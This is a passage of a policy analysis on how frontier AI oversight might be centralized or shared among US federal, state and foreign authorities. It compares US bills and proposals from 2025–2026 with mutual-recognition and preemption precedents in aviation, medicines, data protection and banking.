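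A statute could do more, depending on its wording. If it only named the institute and listed its tasks, a cabinet secretary could no longer redesign the institute by announcement, but the White House could still dismiss a director and withhold a report. To prevent a repeat of 2026, Congress would have to limit the grounds for dismissal and require the institute to publish at least a summary of each test. It might also require officials to obtain the institute's assessment before restricting a model, or soon afterwards in an emergency. The details matter because the Commerce Department used export-control authority that Congress had delegated to it, and the senators still could not tell how it had reached its decision.

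The lack of a statute probably does not fully explain the American institute's record. The British institute's legal powers are no stronger, yet it publishes its work and has influence in government. It has more money and, so far, ministers who want it to succeed. A future government could quickly withdraw that support.

The US institute had no statute in 2024 either, yet it published detailed results on two frontier models with its British partner. In 2026 the White House changed what it wanted from the institute. The lack of a statute left the institute exposed to that change but did not cause it. Congress could therefore repair much of the damage, but only with a law that restricted the president's control over the institute's leadership and reports. Such a law would be considerably harder to pass than a larger budget, particularly since the president would have to sign it or Congress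 would have to override his veto.

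## Lessons from aircraft, medicines, data protection and banking

The president also appoints the heads of America's aviation and drug regulators, yet foreign governments have relied on both agencies' work for decades. A home authority therefore doesn't have to be independent of the president for other governments to trust it. But regulators in those industries spent years building that trust, and they kept the power to act on their own. Some AI bills also resemble the arrangements in data protection and banking, which show what can happen when one authority takes the lead and the others lose much of that power.

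### Aircraft and the Boeing 737 MAX

The authority in the manufacturer's home country certifies an aircraft's design. For Boeing this is the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and for Airbus it is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Other authorities then validate the design, which means they issue their own certificate after a shorter review. Under an agreement in force since 2011, the American and European agencies accept many small design changes without any technical review and concentrate on new or unusual features. The manufacturer therefore proves most of its compliance only once, though the saving is hard to quantify.

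Validating a foreign design doesn't oblige an authority to let the aircraft fly. Each one still controls its own airspace.

The 737 MAX had a system called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down without the pilots asking for it, and it relied on a single sensor. On 29 October 2018 a faulty reading set it off on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, which crashed and killed all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed too, killing 157. Governments then grounded the aircraft in this order:

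- 11 March: China ordered its airlines to stop flying the MAX 8, and Indonesia followed. On the same day the FAA issued a notice to other authorities on the aircraft's continued airworthiness, according to Wings, a Canadian aviation magazine.
- 12 March: Singapore, Australia, Malaysia, Britain and the EU banned or suspended flights. Canada's transport minister said it was too early to consider a ban.
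- 13 March: New Zealand, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam joined them, then Canada, and finally the United States.

The South China Morning Post's *China taking lead to ground Boeing 737 MAX 8 signals challenge* treated China's order to ground the aircraft as a challenge to American authority over aviation. Fortune (2019) described it as more remarkable that old allies such as Britain and Australia had broken with the FAA. By the time Canada acted, the aircraft was still flying only in the United States, according to Aviation Today (2019).

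None of these authorities had much evidence. EASA cited similarities with the Lion Air data, but also noted that it had no direct access to the investigation and that two fatal accidents in less than six months were unusual for such a new aircraft. Canada's minister said that the two flights' vertical movements had a "similar profile", according to DW's *Boeing grounds entire 737 MAX fleet* (2019). The FAA treated the thin evidence as a reason to wait, but the others grounded the aircraft as a precaution. The FAA may have been protecting an American manufacturer, or it may have wanted more proof. Either way, foreign authorities could act without first persuading the FAA.

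The MAX case also shows that a home authority can withhold a warning that others need. After the second crash, foreign authorities grounded the aircraft two days before the FAA did, but no authority had grounded it in the 132 days between the crashes. In December 2018, an internal FAA analysis estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on new software, and the public learned of the estimate a year later, from a congressional committee.

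The foreign validators had also missed the danger before the aircraft entered service. EASA accepted the design in 2017. In October 2019, a joint review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities found that Boeing's documents had not presented MCAS to the FAA as a complete system. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. Foreign validators who depended on the same documents were likely to miss the same thing, so the problem of correlated testers arose in aviation too. Brazil's regulator did notice MCAS and listed it among the changes that pilots needed training on, according to press reports after the first crash, but it did not see how dangerous MCAS was.

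European validation became more demanding after the Boeing 737 MAX was grounded. The FAA let the aircraft fly again on 18 November 2020. EASA took ten weeks longer because it reviewed the flight controls itself and made its own test flights. It also set conditions that the FAA had not, including a procedure that let pilots silence a false stall warning. EASA said it would examine safety-critical systems on later American designs more closely. China did not clear the aircraft until December 2021. The aviation safety agreement between the US and the EU remained in force, but Boeing had to prove more things to both regulators. In late 2020, Congress tightened the rules on delegating certification work to manufacturers.

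### Factory inspections for medicines

Medicines regulators rely on each other for a narrower task, checking whether drug factories follow good manufacturing practice. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its European counterparts accept each other's routine inspections of these factories.

The EU and the United States signed an agreement in 1998 to recognise each other's drug inspections, but never fully carried it out, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026). They signed it before either had checked whether the other's inspections could be trusted. In 2012 Congress gave the FDA power to recognise capable foreign inspectorates and to send them certain trade secrets without the manufacturer's permission, provided the FDA had certified that they could protect the information.

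From 2014, FDA experts watched EU officials audit the national inspectorates of all 28 member states. The audits used 78 indicators and included visits to factories. According to FDA's *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2023), the FDA then read each country's laws, conflict-of-interest rules, samples of inspection reports and inspectors' training records. It did not ask for procedures identical to its own. It recognised the first countries in November 2017 and the last, Slovakia, in July 2019. Germany, with one of the largest drug industries in Europe, was recognised only two weeks before Slovakia. The EU finished its own assessment of the FDA in the summer of 2017.

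The two sides needed nearly five years for one type of inspection. They took until May 2026 to finish the same work for veterinary medicines, and the agreement still doesn't cover human vaccines.

The savings in inspections came slowly at first. By December 2019 the FDA had put off 157 inspections in the EU after reading its partners' information, according to *Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex* (Abdoo, 2019). *MRA*, a note on a trade website, quotes the FDA as saying it had cut routine inspections in the EU by 25% that year. *Drug Safety* (2024), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, counts about 100 European reports that replaced FDA inspections in fiscal year 2019 and more than 160 in 2020. The later figures in the table come from *FDA’s drug quality report notes ‘significant’ uptick in inspections since pandemic* (Eglovitch, 2025) and the FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical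 Quality* for 2025. The final column is the partners' share of the two figures combined.

| Fiscal year | Partner inspections the FDA counted | The FDA's own quality inspections | Partners' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 44 | 522 | 8% |
| 2023 | 190 | 766 | 20% |
| 2024 | 198 | 972 | 17% |
| 2025 | 61 | 1,248 | 5% |

Together these sources give about 750 partner inspections since 2019, excluding 2021. These inspections mattered more because the FDA was short of inspectors, and an agency that cannot hire enough experts has good reason to rely on another agency's. GAO found that the FDA made 36% fewer drug inspections in 2023 than before the pandemic, and that its investigator vacancies rose from 25 to 51 between late 2021 and June 2024.

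The table also shows that such help can be unsteady. The 2022 figure was low because regulators everywhere had been inspecting less during the pandemic, so the partners' help shrank at the same time as the FDA's own capacity. The FDA gives no reason for the fall in 2025. It doesn't seem to have replaced the missing European inspections with its own, since its foreign inspections barely changed that year, from 540 to 546. It did use a record 69 partner inspections to help it decide on pending drug applications, so the fall may be partly because it now uses the reports for other purposes.

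Manufacturers also gained because, since July 2019, EU importers have not had to retest each batch of human medicines made in the United States, provided that the manufacturer tested the batch there and certified it.

Yet the FDA still inspects factories in Europe. It may do so because it has a tip from an informant, because it expects a lawsuit, or because the European inspection covered something else. Some products also fall under different laws. Sunscreen, for example, is a drug in the United States and a cosmetic in Europe. The FDA can ask a European inspectorate to inspect a factory for it, but the inspectorate may not have the staff to do so in time. *More FDA Inspections again*, from the same trade website, estimates that about three-quarters of the FDA's inspections in the EU in 2023 fell within the agreement's scope, so a good deal of duplication remains.

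Partners also need to write usable reports. GAO mentions a regulator outside the agreement that sent the FDA three pages with too few details. A regulator given only a safety institute's summary of a model test would be in much the same position as the FDA.

### Separate approval decisions

The FDA and the EU share information about drug factories but decide separately whether a drug is safe and effective enough to sell. Advocates of mutual recognition for AI tend to leave out this separation. According to the FDA, neither side has to follow the other's enforcement action after an inspection, and either can inspect any factory in the other's territory at any time. The routine exchange excludes inspections tied to a particular drug application, although a partner's report can help the FDA decide whether it needs one.

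Separate regulators sometimes reach different decisions on the same medicine. In June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, on disputed evidence. That December the European agency's committee recommended refusing it. In the best-known case, the FDA was the stricter regulator. Thalidomide was sold in West Germany and Britain from the late 1950s, but an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, held up its American approval because she wanted better safety data. The drug caused severe malformations in more than 10,000 children worldwide, very few of them in the United States. If the FDA had been bound to accept the home authority's decision, Americans would have had the drug as well.

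Separate approval also has drawbacks. Patients wait longer for good drugs in countries that decide later, and companies have to prepare several applications. Governments evidently accept these drawbacks, since they have shared inspections for years but have not merged approvals across the Atlantic.

### One audit for medical devices

Medical device regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States share audits of manufacturers through the Medical Device Single Audit Program, which they run together. A private organisation visits a manufacturer once and checks it against ISO 13485, an international standard for quality management, and each participating country's special requirements. The regulators jointly assess the auditors, partly by watching them at work. The EU and Britain are only observers, according to the FDA's *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP)*.

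Companies were slow to volunteer for the shared audit of medical device manufacturers (MDSAP). Halfway through a three-year pilot that began in 2014, regulators had recruited 45 manufacturers against a target of 330, Medtech Insight's *FDA Report* found. Canada then announced that from 2019 it would accept only this audit for most devices. The number of participating sites rose from 229 at the start of 2017 to 3,734 two years later, and was above 7,300 by 2026. *Remarks by Associate Commissioner Mark Abdoo at the MDSAP Forum* (2022) cites the Canadian rule as a driver of the growth. A shared audit seems to spread much faster when at least one sizeable market requires it.

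In *Using MDSAP in reliance*, Ishibashi (2026) counts 31,426 MDSAP audits in 82 countries between January 2018 and May 2025. He also reports a Japanese survey in which 85% of organisations said the programme had let them reduce on-site audits, but only 67.5% saw a cost benefit. He does not say how many organisations answered. The gap is plausible because a longer combined audit can cost nearly as much as the separate visits it replaces.

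Each country decides how to use the report, but none treats a good audit as approval of the device. Brazil uses it to grant the manufacturing certificate that higher-risk devices need. The FDA can take a company off its list for routine inspections, and it can use a report to close some warning letters or help justify stopping imports. South Korea, an affiliate rather than a full member, waives its own inspection unless the audit found one problem of the most serious grade or two of the next most serious. At the workshop where Ishibashi spoke, a Korean official said that companies submitted 54 audit reports or certificates in 2025 and that 40 of them led to a waiver.

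Manufacturers pay the auditors, which creates a conflict of interest. The five regulators try to control it by reviewing the auditors' work and withdrawing recognition if necessary. AI developers under September's White House accord will also pay their auditors, but no group of governments has promised to oversee those auditors.

It is hard to tell whether recognition agreements make products safer. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine examined such agreements around the world for the FDA and found little data on their successes and problems, as Abdoo acknowledges. There are good counts of the inspections avoided, but little is known about whether more faults were missed as a result.

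### Ireland and the EU's one-stop shop

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, most cross-border cases are led by the authority in the country where the company has its main European establishment. For Meta, Google, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok, that is Ireland's Data Protection Commission. The lead authority investigates and drafts a decision. Authorities in other countries then have four weeks to object, and if they and the lead authority cannot agree, a board of all the national authorities votes on the dispute.

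A company benefits by dealing with one investigator instead of nearly thirty. In 2012 the European Commission predicted that the new law would save businesses about €2.3 billion a year, but that was the expected gain from replacing many national laws with one, so it is weak evidence of how much a lead authority saves.

The design put much of Europe's oversight of large technology companies in one small country. By the end of 2021 the Irish commission had received 969 cross-border complaints as lead authority and concluded 588 (61%) of them. Ten companies accounted for 86% of the complaints. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, said in 2021 that 98% of the major cases referred to Ireland were unresolved. Both figures can be right, because the regulator counted every complaint, including many that it settled by agreement, while the campaigners counted major cases that needed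 a formal decision.

The other authorities often thought Ireland too lenient:

| Case | Ireland's draft | Result after the board's vote |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp's privacy notices, 2021 | A fine of up to €50m | €225m |
| Advertising on Facebook and Instagram, 2023 | Meta could rely on its contract with users | It could not, and the fines came to €390m |
| Facebook data sent to the United States, 2023 | No fine | €1.2bn |

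In 2023 the civil liberties group calculated that the board had overruled three-quarters of Ireland's decisions in EU-wide cases. Critics suspect that Ireland is reluctant to punish these companies because it depends on them for jobs and tax revenue. The commission's defenders reply that it has had to build cases that would survive years of litigation against very rich opponents. The overruled decisions fit the critics' explanation better, but they can't prove a motive, and national authorities also disagreed honestly about what a new law meant.

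Delay did more damage than leniency, because the board could correct a weak draft decision but couldn't act until it received one. Campaigners filed complaints about Facebook and Instagram on the day the law took effect. Ireland sent its draft decision in the Facebook case about 41 months later, and the final decisions on both services came in January 2023, more than four and a half years after the complaints.

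Other authorities did keep an emergency power, which Norway used in July 2023 to temporarily ban Meta's behavioural advertising on its own territory. In October the board extended the ban across the European Economic Area. Italy could act alone against ChatGPT in spring 2023 because OpenAI had no main establishment in the EU at the time, and so no lead authority.

In 2025 the EU adopted a regulation to speed up cross-border data protection cases. The lead authority will normally have 15 months to produce a draft decision, with up to 12 more in complex cases, and it will have to share its view of the main issues with its counterparts early. The rules apply from April 2027, so there are no results yet. Even with the full extension, 27 months would be a clear improvement on 41. The regulation doesn't change the basic structure, so a company's choice of headquarters will still determine which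 authority investigates it.

The AI Act avoids this problem for general-purpose models by giving their supervision to the European Commission, so a developer can't pick its lead supervisor by opening an office in Dublin. Mutual recognition between countries could bring the problem back if the home authority's decision bound all the other authorities.

### State lending laws before 2008

The banking case is the closest American precedent for ceiling preemption. American banks can have a state or a national charter, and a federal agency, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), supervises national banks. In 1999, states began passing laws against predatory mortgages, for example by limiting the penalties that borrowers pay for repaying early. In January 2004 the OCC exempted national banks from most of these laws, saying that banks needed uniform rules to lend across the country.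 It replaced the state rules with a general federal standard that barred lending based mainly on what the home would sell for in foreclosure. State-chartered banks and independent mortgage companies still had to follow the state laws.

Researchers could therefore compare lenders that state laws had suddenly stopped covering with lenders still covered by the same laws. They tested whether national banks changed more than other lenders in the same state, and whether this happened only in states with a strict law. Looking only at national banks before and after the change would have been misleading, because mortgage lending was becoming riskier everywhere.

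Lei Ding, Roberto Quercia, Carolina Reid and Alan White found in the *Journal of Policy Analysis and Management* in 2012 that national banks made riskier loans after they were exempted from state lending laws, relative to lenders that stayed under those laws, and that some kinds of these loans defaulted more often. Marco Di Maggio, Amir Kermani and Sanket Korgaonkar found in *Management Science* in 2019 that national banks made more loans with prepayment penalties, which many of the state laws had restricted. They also found that where national banks had a large share of the market, other lenders responded by making more loans of risky kinds that the state laws did not expressly forbid, such as those that delayed repayment of the principal.

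That last result matters for the method as well as the policy, because if the exemption also changed the comparison group's behaviour, comparing the two groups understates its full effect.

Preemption had benefits while the boom lasted. In a 2017 paper in the *Review of Financial Studies*, Di Maggio and Kermani used the same exemption to trace the effects of easier credit. Counties where the exemption expanded lending more had faster growth in house prices and local employment, then a sharper fall in both, so a study that ended in 2006 would have made preemption look successful.

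The studies support the conclusion that replacing specific state limits with a looser federal standard led to more of the lending that the states had tried to stop. They do not show that preemption caused the financial crisis. The OCC argued that national banks made only a small share of subprime loans, and state-supervised lenders outside its authority made many of the worst ones.

The OCC also had a reason to please banks, because their fees fund it and they can switch charters. JPMorgan Chase and HSBC moved their main American banks to national charters in 2004. They may have wanted uniform rules for ordinary business reasons, but the OCC's income rose when they switched.

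Congress partly reversed course in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. National banks kept some protection from state consumer laws, but generally only where a law discriminates against them or "prevents or significantly interferes with" their powers. The OCC must decide case by case, with substantial evidence, whether a state law meets that test. Banks' subsidiaries lost the exemption altogether, and state attorneys general gained power to enforce rules from a new federal consumer bureau. It is still unclear which state laws national banks must follow. In *Cantero v. Bank of America*, a 2024 case about interest on mortgage escrow accounts, the Supreme Court sent the dispute back to a lower court with instructions to compare the state law with earlier cases.

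### How far AI resembles these industries

Medicines regulators were the most careful of the four groups in setting out the conditions for relying on each other, so their agreement is a useful checklist for AI oversight.

| Condition | Medicines factories, US and EU | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A common standard | Long-established rules on manufacturing practice | No agreed pass mark |
| Proof of the other side's competence | Nearly five years of observed audits and document reviews | Joint exercises on test methods, but no audit of one institute by another |
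| Full reports | Shared, including trade secrets | Some findings classified, most American reports unpublished |
| Reliance in both directions | Yes | Mostly on the United States |
| A right to check again | Yes, at any time | By law for the EU, by consent for Britain |
| A stable thing to inspect | A factory, revisited periodically | A model and safeguards that can change in weeks |

The most obvious gap in AI testing is the lack of a standard. An American and a French inspector can disagree about a drug factory, and the FDA accepts this because each inspection shows conditions only at the time of the visit, but both inspectors can look up the rule they disagree about. The joint tests showed that two AI institutes running the same benchmark may not even agree on how to count a correct answer.

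Changes after release are a familiar problem in aviation. Regulators certified the Boeing 737 MAX as a new version of an aircraft first approved in 1967, so much of the earlier approval carried over, but the danger lay in one of the parts that had changed. A developer that calls its model 5.1 similarly implies that little has changed since version 5. Any agreement to accept another country's test would have to specify which changes end that acceptance, because testing one version does not show that a later one is safe. Those changes should probably include greater capability from further training, weaker safeguards, and new tools that let the model act on its own.

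The third difference is that reliance on other countries' tests would run mostly one way for frontier AI, which is harder to fix by writing better rules. The United States and the EU each have a large aircraft maker and a large drug industry. If the FAA ignored European concerns about Boeing, EASA could create difficulties for Boeing, and the FAA could do the same to Airbus. Most frontier AI developers, however, are in the United States or China, and nobody expects those two countries to accept each other's tests soon. Britain and the EU would accept many American results and offer few in return, so the United States would have less reason to keep them satisfied.

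The volume of work also differs. The FDA has thousands of factories to inspect, so the inspections saved could justify the years spent assessing European inspectorates. If five American developers each release two major models a year, full recognition would save a foreign institute ten tests annually. That saving is worth having because evaluators are so scarce, but it is much smaller than the nearly 200 factory inspections the FDA avoided in a good year.

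The banking evidence applies only partly to AI. Lenders made millions of loans, only some of which fell under state law, so researchers could measure the effect of preemption. The same few frontier models are on sale in every state, so nobody could run that comparison for the frontier laws. Still, the banking case gives some support to the theoretical warning about weak ceilings, because the effect of preemption depended on how much protection the federal standard offered compared with the rules it replaced.

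For AI, the most promising lesson may be the distinction between inspecting a factory and approving a drug. A developer's procedures for protecting its weights, recording incidents and following its own safety framework resemble a factory's. They change slowly and an auditor can check them on site, so a second visit a month later would add little. Authorities could share those audits. Deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release is closer to drug approval, which governments have kept for themselves, and a second opinion is most likely to catch something serious at that stage.

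### Can an agreement produce the standard it needs?

Supporters of recognition have a good answer to the objection about standards. They can argue that standards mature because regulators have to rely on each other, so recognition should come before the standard is settled.

The device programme offers some support. In 2022 the FDA was rewriting its own quality rules to bring them closer to ISO 13485, and Abdoo said the single audit had played an integral role in the draft. The final rule took effect in February 2026. South Korea's seven-day deadline for audit reports clashed with the programme's 45 days, so the country kept seven days for telling the company about problems and extended the deadline for the full report to 45. Officials fix small conflicts like this when they have to use each other's paperwork. International device regulators also maintain a shared set of codes for describing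 accidents, so that the same code means the same fault everywhere. In 2025 they considered 380 requests for changes and carried out 128.

But ISO 13485 dates from 1996, and the FDA had decades of experience with factory rules before it assessed any European inspectorate. These agreements improved and aligned existing standards, so they are weaker evidence that an agreement can create a standard where none exists.

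The failed agreement of 1998, however, shows that a signed text and workable standards are not enough. American and European officials had both, but the recognition the agreement promised did not happen for nearly two decades. The version that worked came with observed audits, a law that allowed regulators to exchange confidential information, and separate decisions on each country, so that an inspectorate that was not ready could be refused.

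An AI agreement built that way could start with shared codes for incidents, which California and the EU define differently, and with audits of developers' security. Institutes could watch each other test a few models before accepting results they had not checked themselves. The FDA needed five years to do this with 28 inspectorates. Two or three safety institutes should need less time, although the American one would first have to let its partners read its reports.

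## Proposals for a single national authority

The American proposals of 2025 and 2026 would mostly centralize the legal standard, taking power mainly from state legislatures. Few of them would leave only one body to test models, receive incident reports or bring cases.

### Letting one set of rules count as another

In August 2025, about a month before California's legislature passed SB 53, OpenAI wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom to request deemed compliance. It asked California to treat a developer as meeting the state's rules if the developer had signed the EU's code of practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency such as the US institute.

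These two substitutes are very different. The EU Code's safety chapter covers more risks than SB 53 does, and the Commission can now enforce the duties behind it, but the institute's agreements have no legal force and don't require a public report. A developer could have satisfied California by signing one of these agreements, which it was free to abandon a week later. California would then have lost its standard and most of its enforcement, and no other authority would have replaced them.

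California and New York adopted only the narrow version, which lets a federal standard replace their own for incident reports. In California, the federal standard must be at least roughly as strict as the state's. A developer that opts for it and then breaks it also breaks California law, so both the state and federal governments could punish the breach.

The state decides whether the federal rule is good enough, so it gives up little. But the clause is useful only once a suitable federal rule exists. The Super Intelligence Force's planned breach-warning system might qualify if it came with published guidance as demanding as the states' own rules.

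### OpenAI's blueprint and the timing of preemption

Ten months later, OpenAI asked for much more. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require the most capable models to undergo an evaluation by CAISI, as the US institute was then called, before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block the release. The developer would publish the findings and explain how it had responded.

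The plan would require companies to have their models tested by one examiner. They could still voluntarily share models with other testers, because OpenAI says it does not want "a single institutional gatekeeper". Congress would preempt state laws on "the same frontier safety risks", leaving a single legal standard. The plan does not specify who would receive incident reports or bring cases, so several authorities could keep those functions.

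CAISI would have to finish each evaluation by a legal deadline. If it ran out of time or staff, the developer could release the model without penalty. If ten models a year needed evaluation and CAISI could complete only six, developers could legally release the other four untested. Congress could increase the number of untested releases just by cutting CAISI's budget.

Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of the blueprint for the Institute for Security and Technology, also argues that the duty would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity. Her main objection is that state law could disappear years before its replacement worked. Congress can preempt state laws on the day a federal law passes, but there are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones. She adds that the blueprint never defines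 "severe risk", and that companies and states would litigate over where frontier safety ends and consumer protection begins.

The best reply to Khan is that the state laws don't require government tests of models either. Preempting them would remove requirements for safety frameworks, audits and incident reports, which Congress could replace without new science. Khan thinks the transparency rules are the part officials could set up fastest. OpenAI also wants preemption to come after a federal framework is "in place", and wants CAISI to build up its staff before evaluations become mandatory.

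That reply deals with the missing test methods, but a new federal office would still need time to write rules and hire people, even if its only job were to read reports. "In place" could mean the day the president signs the law or the day the office can do its work. Congress could remove most of the risk by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal duty took effect.

### Attempts to remove state rules

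Early federal attempts to preempt state AI laws included nothing to replace them. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. An attempt to attach preemption to the annual defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times. In November 2025 President Trump said that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*).

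Executive Order 14365 followed on 11 December. A president cannot repeal state laws by order, so the order put pressure on states instead. Broadband Breakfast reports that it directed the attorney general to form a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal law would override a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflicted. The civil liberties group EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

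Neither the task force nor the FTC's theory seems to have produced a court ruling by late November. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's law, but the state replaced it with a milder one before any court decided the cases. The suits may have contributed to that change, though the governor had his own doubts about the original law.

The White House also lobbied states directly. Utah's HB 286, the bill by Doug Fiefia that resembled California's law, cleared a state House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026, a White House office wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill then died in the Senate, and Broadband Breakfast says the letter helped stop it. If so, the administration achieved the effect of preemption in one state without a statute or a lawsuit.

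On 20 March 2026 the White House published a framework in which it asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The June order on early access to models gives little basis for preempting state laws, because its programme is voluntary and leaves little for a state law to conflict with.

If these efforts had succeeded on their own, they would have taken standards and enforcement away from the states without assigning them to a federal body. Developers would have had fewer authorities to deal with, which is a different goal from creating one good national authority.

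### The June draft

The Great American AI Act offered a replacement for the state laws it would have frozen. Its three-year bar applied to laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026).

The draft would have written CAISI into law and authorized $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. This is ten times its current funding from Congress and slightly more than the British institute's estimated budget. Congress would still have needed a separate vote to provide the money, because an authorization only permits the spending.

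Large developers would also have needed regular checks by "independent verification organizations", private assessors licensed by CAISI. State attorneys general could have asked for the assessors' reports and enforced the federal rules. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) argues that with one standard and several enforcers, the federal government "isn't a single point of failure".

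Reports disagreed about whether the draft would displace the three state frontier laws. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* said the draft would not override the Illinois law and others like it, while DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) said it could preempt all three. The second reading is more convincing because, according to Tech Times, the sponsors' FAQ said the draft would "federalize" these laws, and a state can't keep enforcing its own version of a law that Congress has replaced.

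### What the FRONTIER Act would centralize

On 23 July the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It would give most of the new powers to an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write the rules, receive incident reports and license private assessors. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office does not mention CAISI. The best-known bill for a national standard would therefore add another federal office instead of making the institute the single authority.

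Several of the bill's duties are stricter than the states':

- Theft of a model's weights is a reportable incident even if nobody is hurt, which closes a gap in the three state laws.
- A developer counts as large if it has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. A company that spends heavily but sells little could qualify without meeting the states' $500 million revenue test.
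- Penalties can reach $1 million per violation for each day. A developer that breaks a rule for 30 days could owe $30 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in California.
- The very largest developers need a licensed assessor to judge whether their safety measures are adequate. The Illinois audit checks only whether a company follows the law and its own framework.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), private assessors would see a company's full records and report to the company and the Under Secretary every six months, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that views the bill favorably. The bill defines risk mitigation as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Assessors would have to make that comparison, though there is no standard method for it.

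Section 9(b) of the July bill would preempt state laws by barring states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" on catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits and assessments, or incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, rules for businesses that use AI, protections for children and control over their own purchases. The July bill would preempt fewer state laws than the June draft, but the section has no expiry date.

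The word "new" could refer to any duty beyond those in federal law, or only to duties that states create after the bill passes. According to the sponsors' summary, the clause is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws, and the word "enforce" suggests that it covers existing laws. But a state could still argue in court that its older duties are not new.

The clause doesn't match the federal duties exactly. Its incident-reporting part covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", whether or not the model is a frontier one. A state might therefore be unable to make the developer of a smaller medical model report dangerous failures, even though the federal bill would impose no duties on that developer. None of the three areas plainly includes a ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model, which New York once considered, so states might keep the power to impose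 one.

Whistleblower rules also fall outside the three areas, so California's and Illinois's would probably survive. They matter because the July bill dropped the June draft's protections for employees. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure* criticizes the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations.

The bill would also create the timing gap Khan described. Section 9 has no delayed start, but developers would have a year to publish a federal framework and hire an auditor. If the bill became law on 1 July 2027, California and New York might lose their framework rules that day, while the federal replacement would not bind anyone until July 2028. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, supports the bill but wants state laws to stand until their federal replacements are ready, according to a statement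 on Capitol Releases.

The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them. If cheaper training methods made smaller models dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

### Who could bring a case or stop a model

State attorneys general who opt in could sue under the July bill, as they could have under the June draft, but the federal attorney general would have priority in cases about private assessments. A state could not start a case while a federal case over the same violations was under way, and a later federal case would pause a state's. The pause would end if a court dismissed the federal case without a binding decision on the merits. An administration that wanted to protect a company could file a case and settle it cheaply, which might prevent a state from pursuing the same violations. State enforcement would therefore be a weaker backup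 to federal enforcement in these cases than it appears.

Section 8 would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but could ignore the advice. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only after a new finding. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on these grounds.

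Section 8 responds to a real problem. LawAI, a legal research group, argues that the government now relies on powers of doubtful legality that Congress did not design for frontier AI, and that affected companies get no due process. If section 8 had been in force when the government suspended Claude Fable 5 in June, Anthropic would have been entitled to learn what the danger was and what would end the suspension. Two committees in each chamber of Congress would have received a copy of the order within three days.

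The company would still have had little chance to challenge the order in time. It could have asked for a hearing, but the Secretary would have had 30 days to decide, and the June restrictions lasted only 18. The courts could not review a provisional order until a final one was issued, except on constitutional grounds. An administration could also say that an order rested on ordinary national security concerns, and the company would then have to persuade a court that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

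The table compares what each of the three main texts would centralize.

| | Testing | Incident reports | Legal standard | Enforcement | Who loses power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | One compulsory federal test, others voluntary | Recipient left open | One federal standard for frontier safety | Left open | State legislatures |
| June draft | A larger CAISI and private assessors | Federal and state regulators | One standard for developing models, for three years | Federal and state attorneys general | State legislatures, temporarily |
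| FRONTIER Act, July text | Private assessors of the largest developers | Under Secretary, with reports to state attorneys general who opt in | One standard in three areas, permanently | Federal and state attorneys general, with federal priority in some cases | State legislatures and agencies |

### One audit under a ceiling, a floor and deemed compliance

On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that replaced the ceiling with "floor preemption". Broadband Breakfast reported ten days later that the full text had not appeared, so it is unclear how the bill would define a "more protective" state law.

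To see the difference, suppose Illinois requires an annual outside audit, and Congress passes a law that requires frameworks and incident reports but no audit.

- Under a ceiling that covers audits, Illinois cannot enforce its rule and the developer can skip the audit. Congress makes the decision when it writes the list of subjects that states may not touch.
- Under a floor, the developer still needs the audit, because a law with an audit protects people more than the same law without one. A court would probably find this an easy case.
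- Under deemed compliance, Illinois decides whether the federal duties are good enough to replace its audit. It could refuse, or it could accept them only for models that a government institute has tested.

A ceiling saves the developer the most money here, though a floor may save it none. The July bill would make less difference because it requires its own annual audit, so an Illinois developer would exchange a state audit for a similar federal one.

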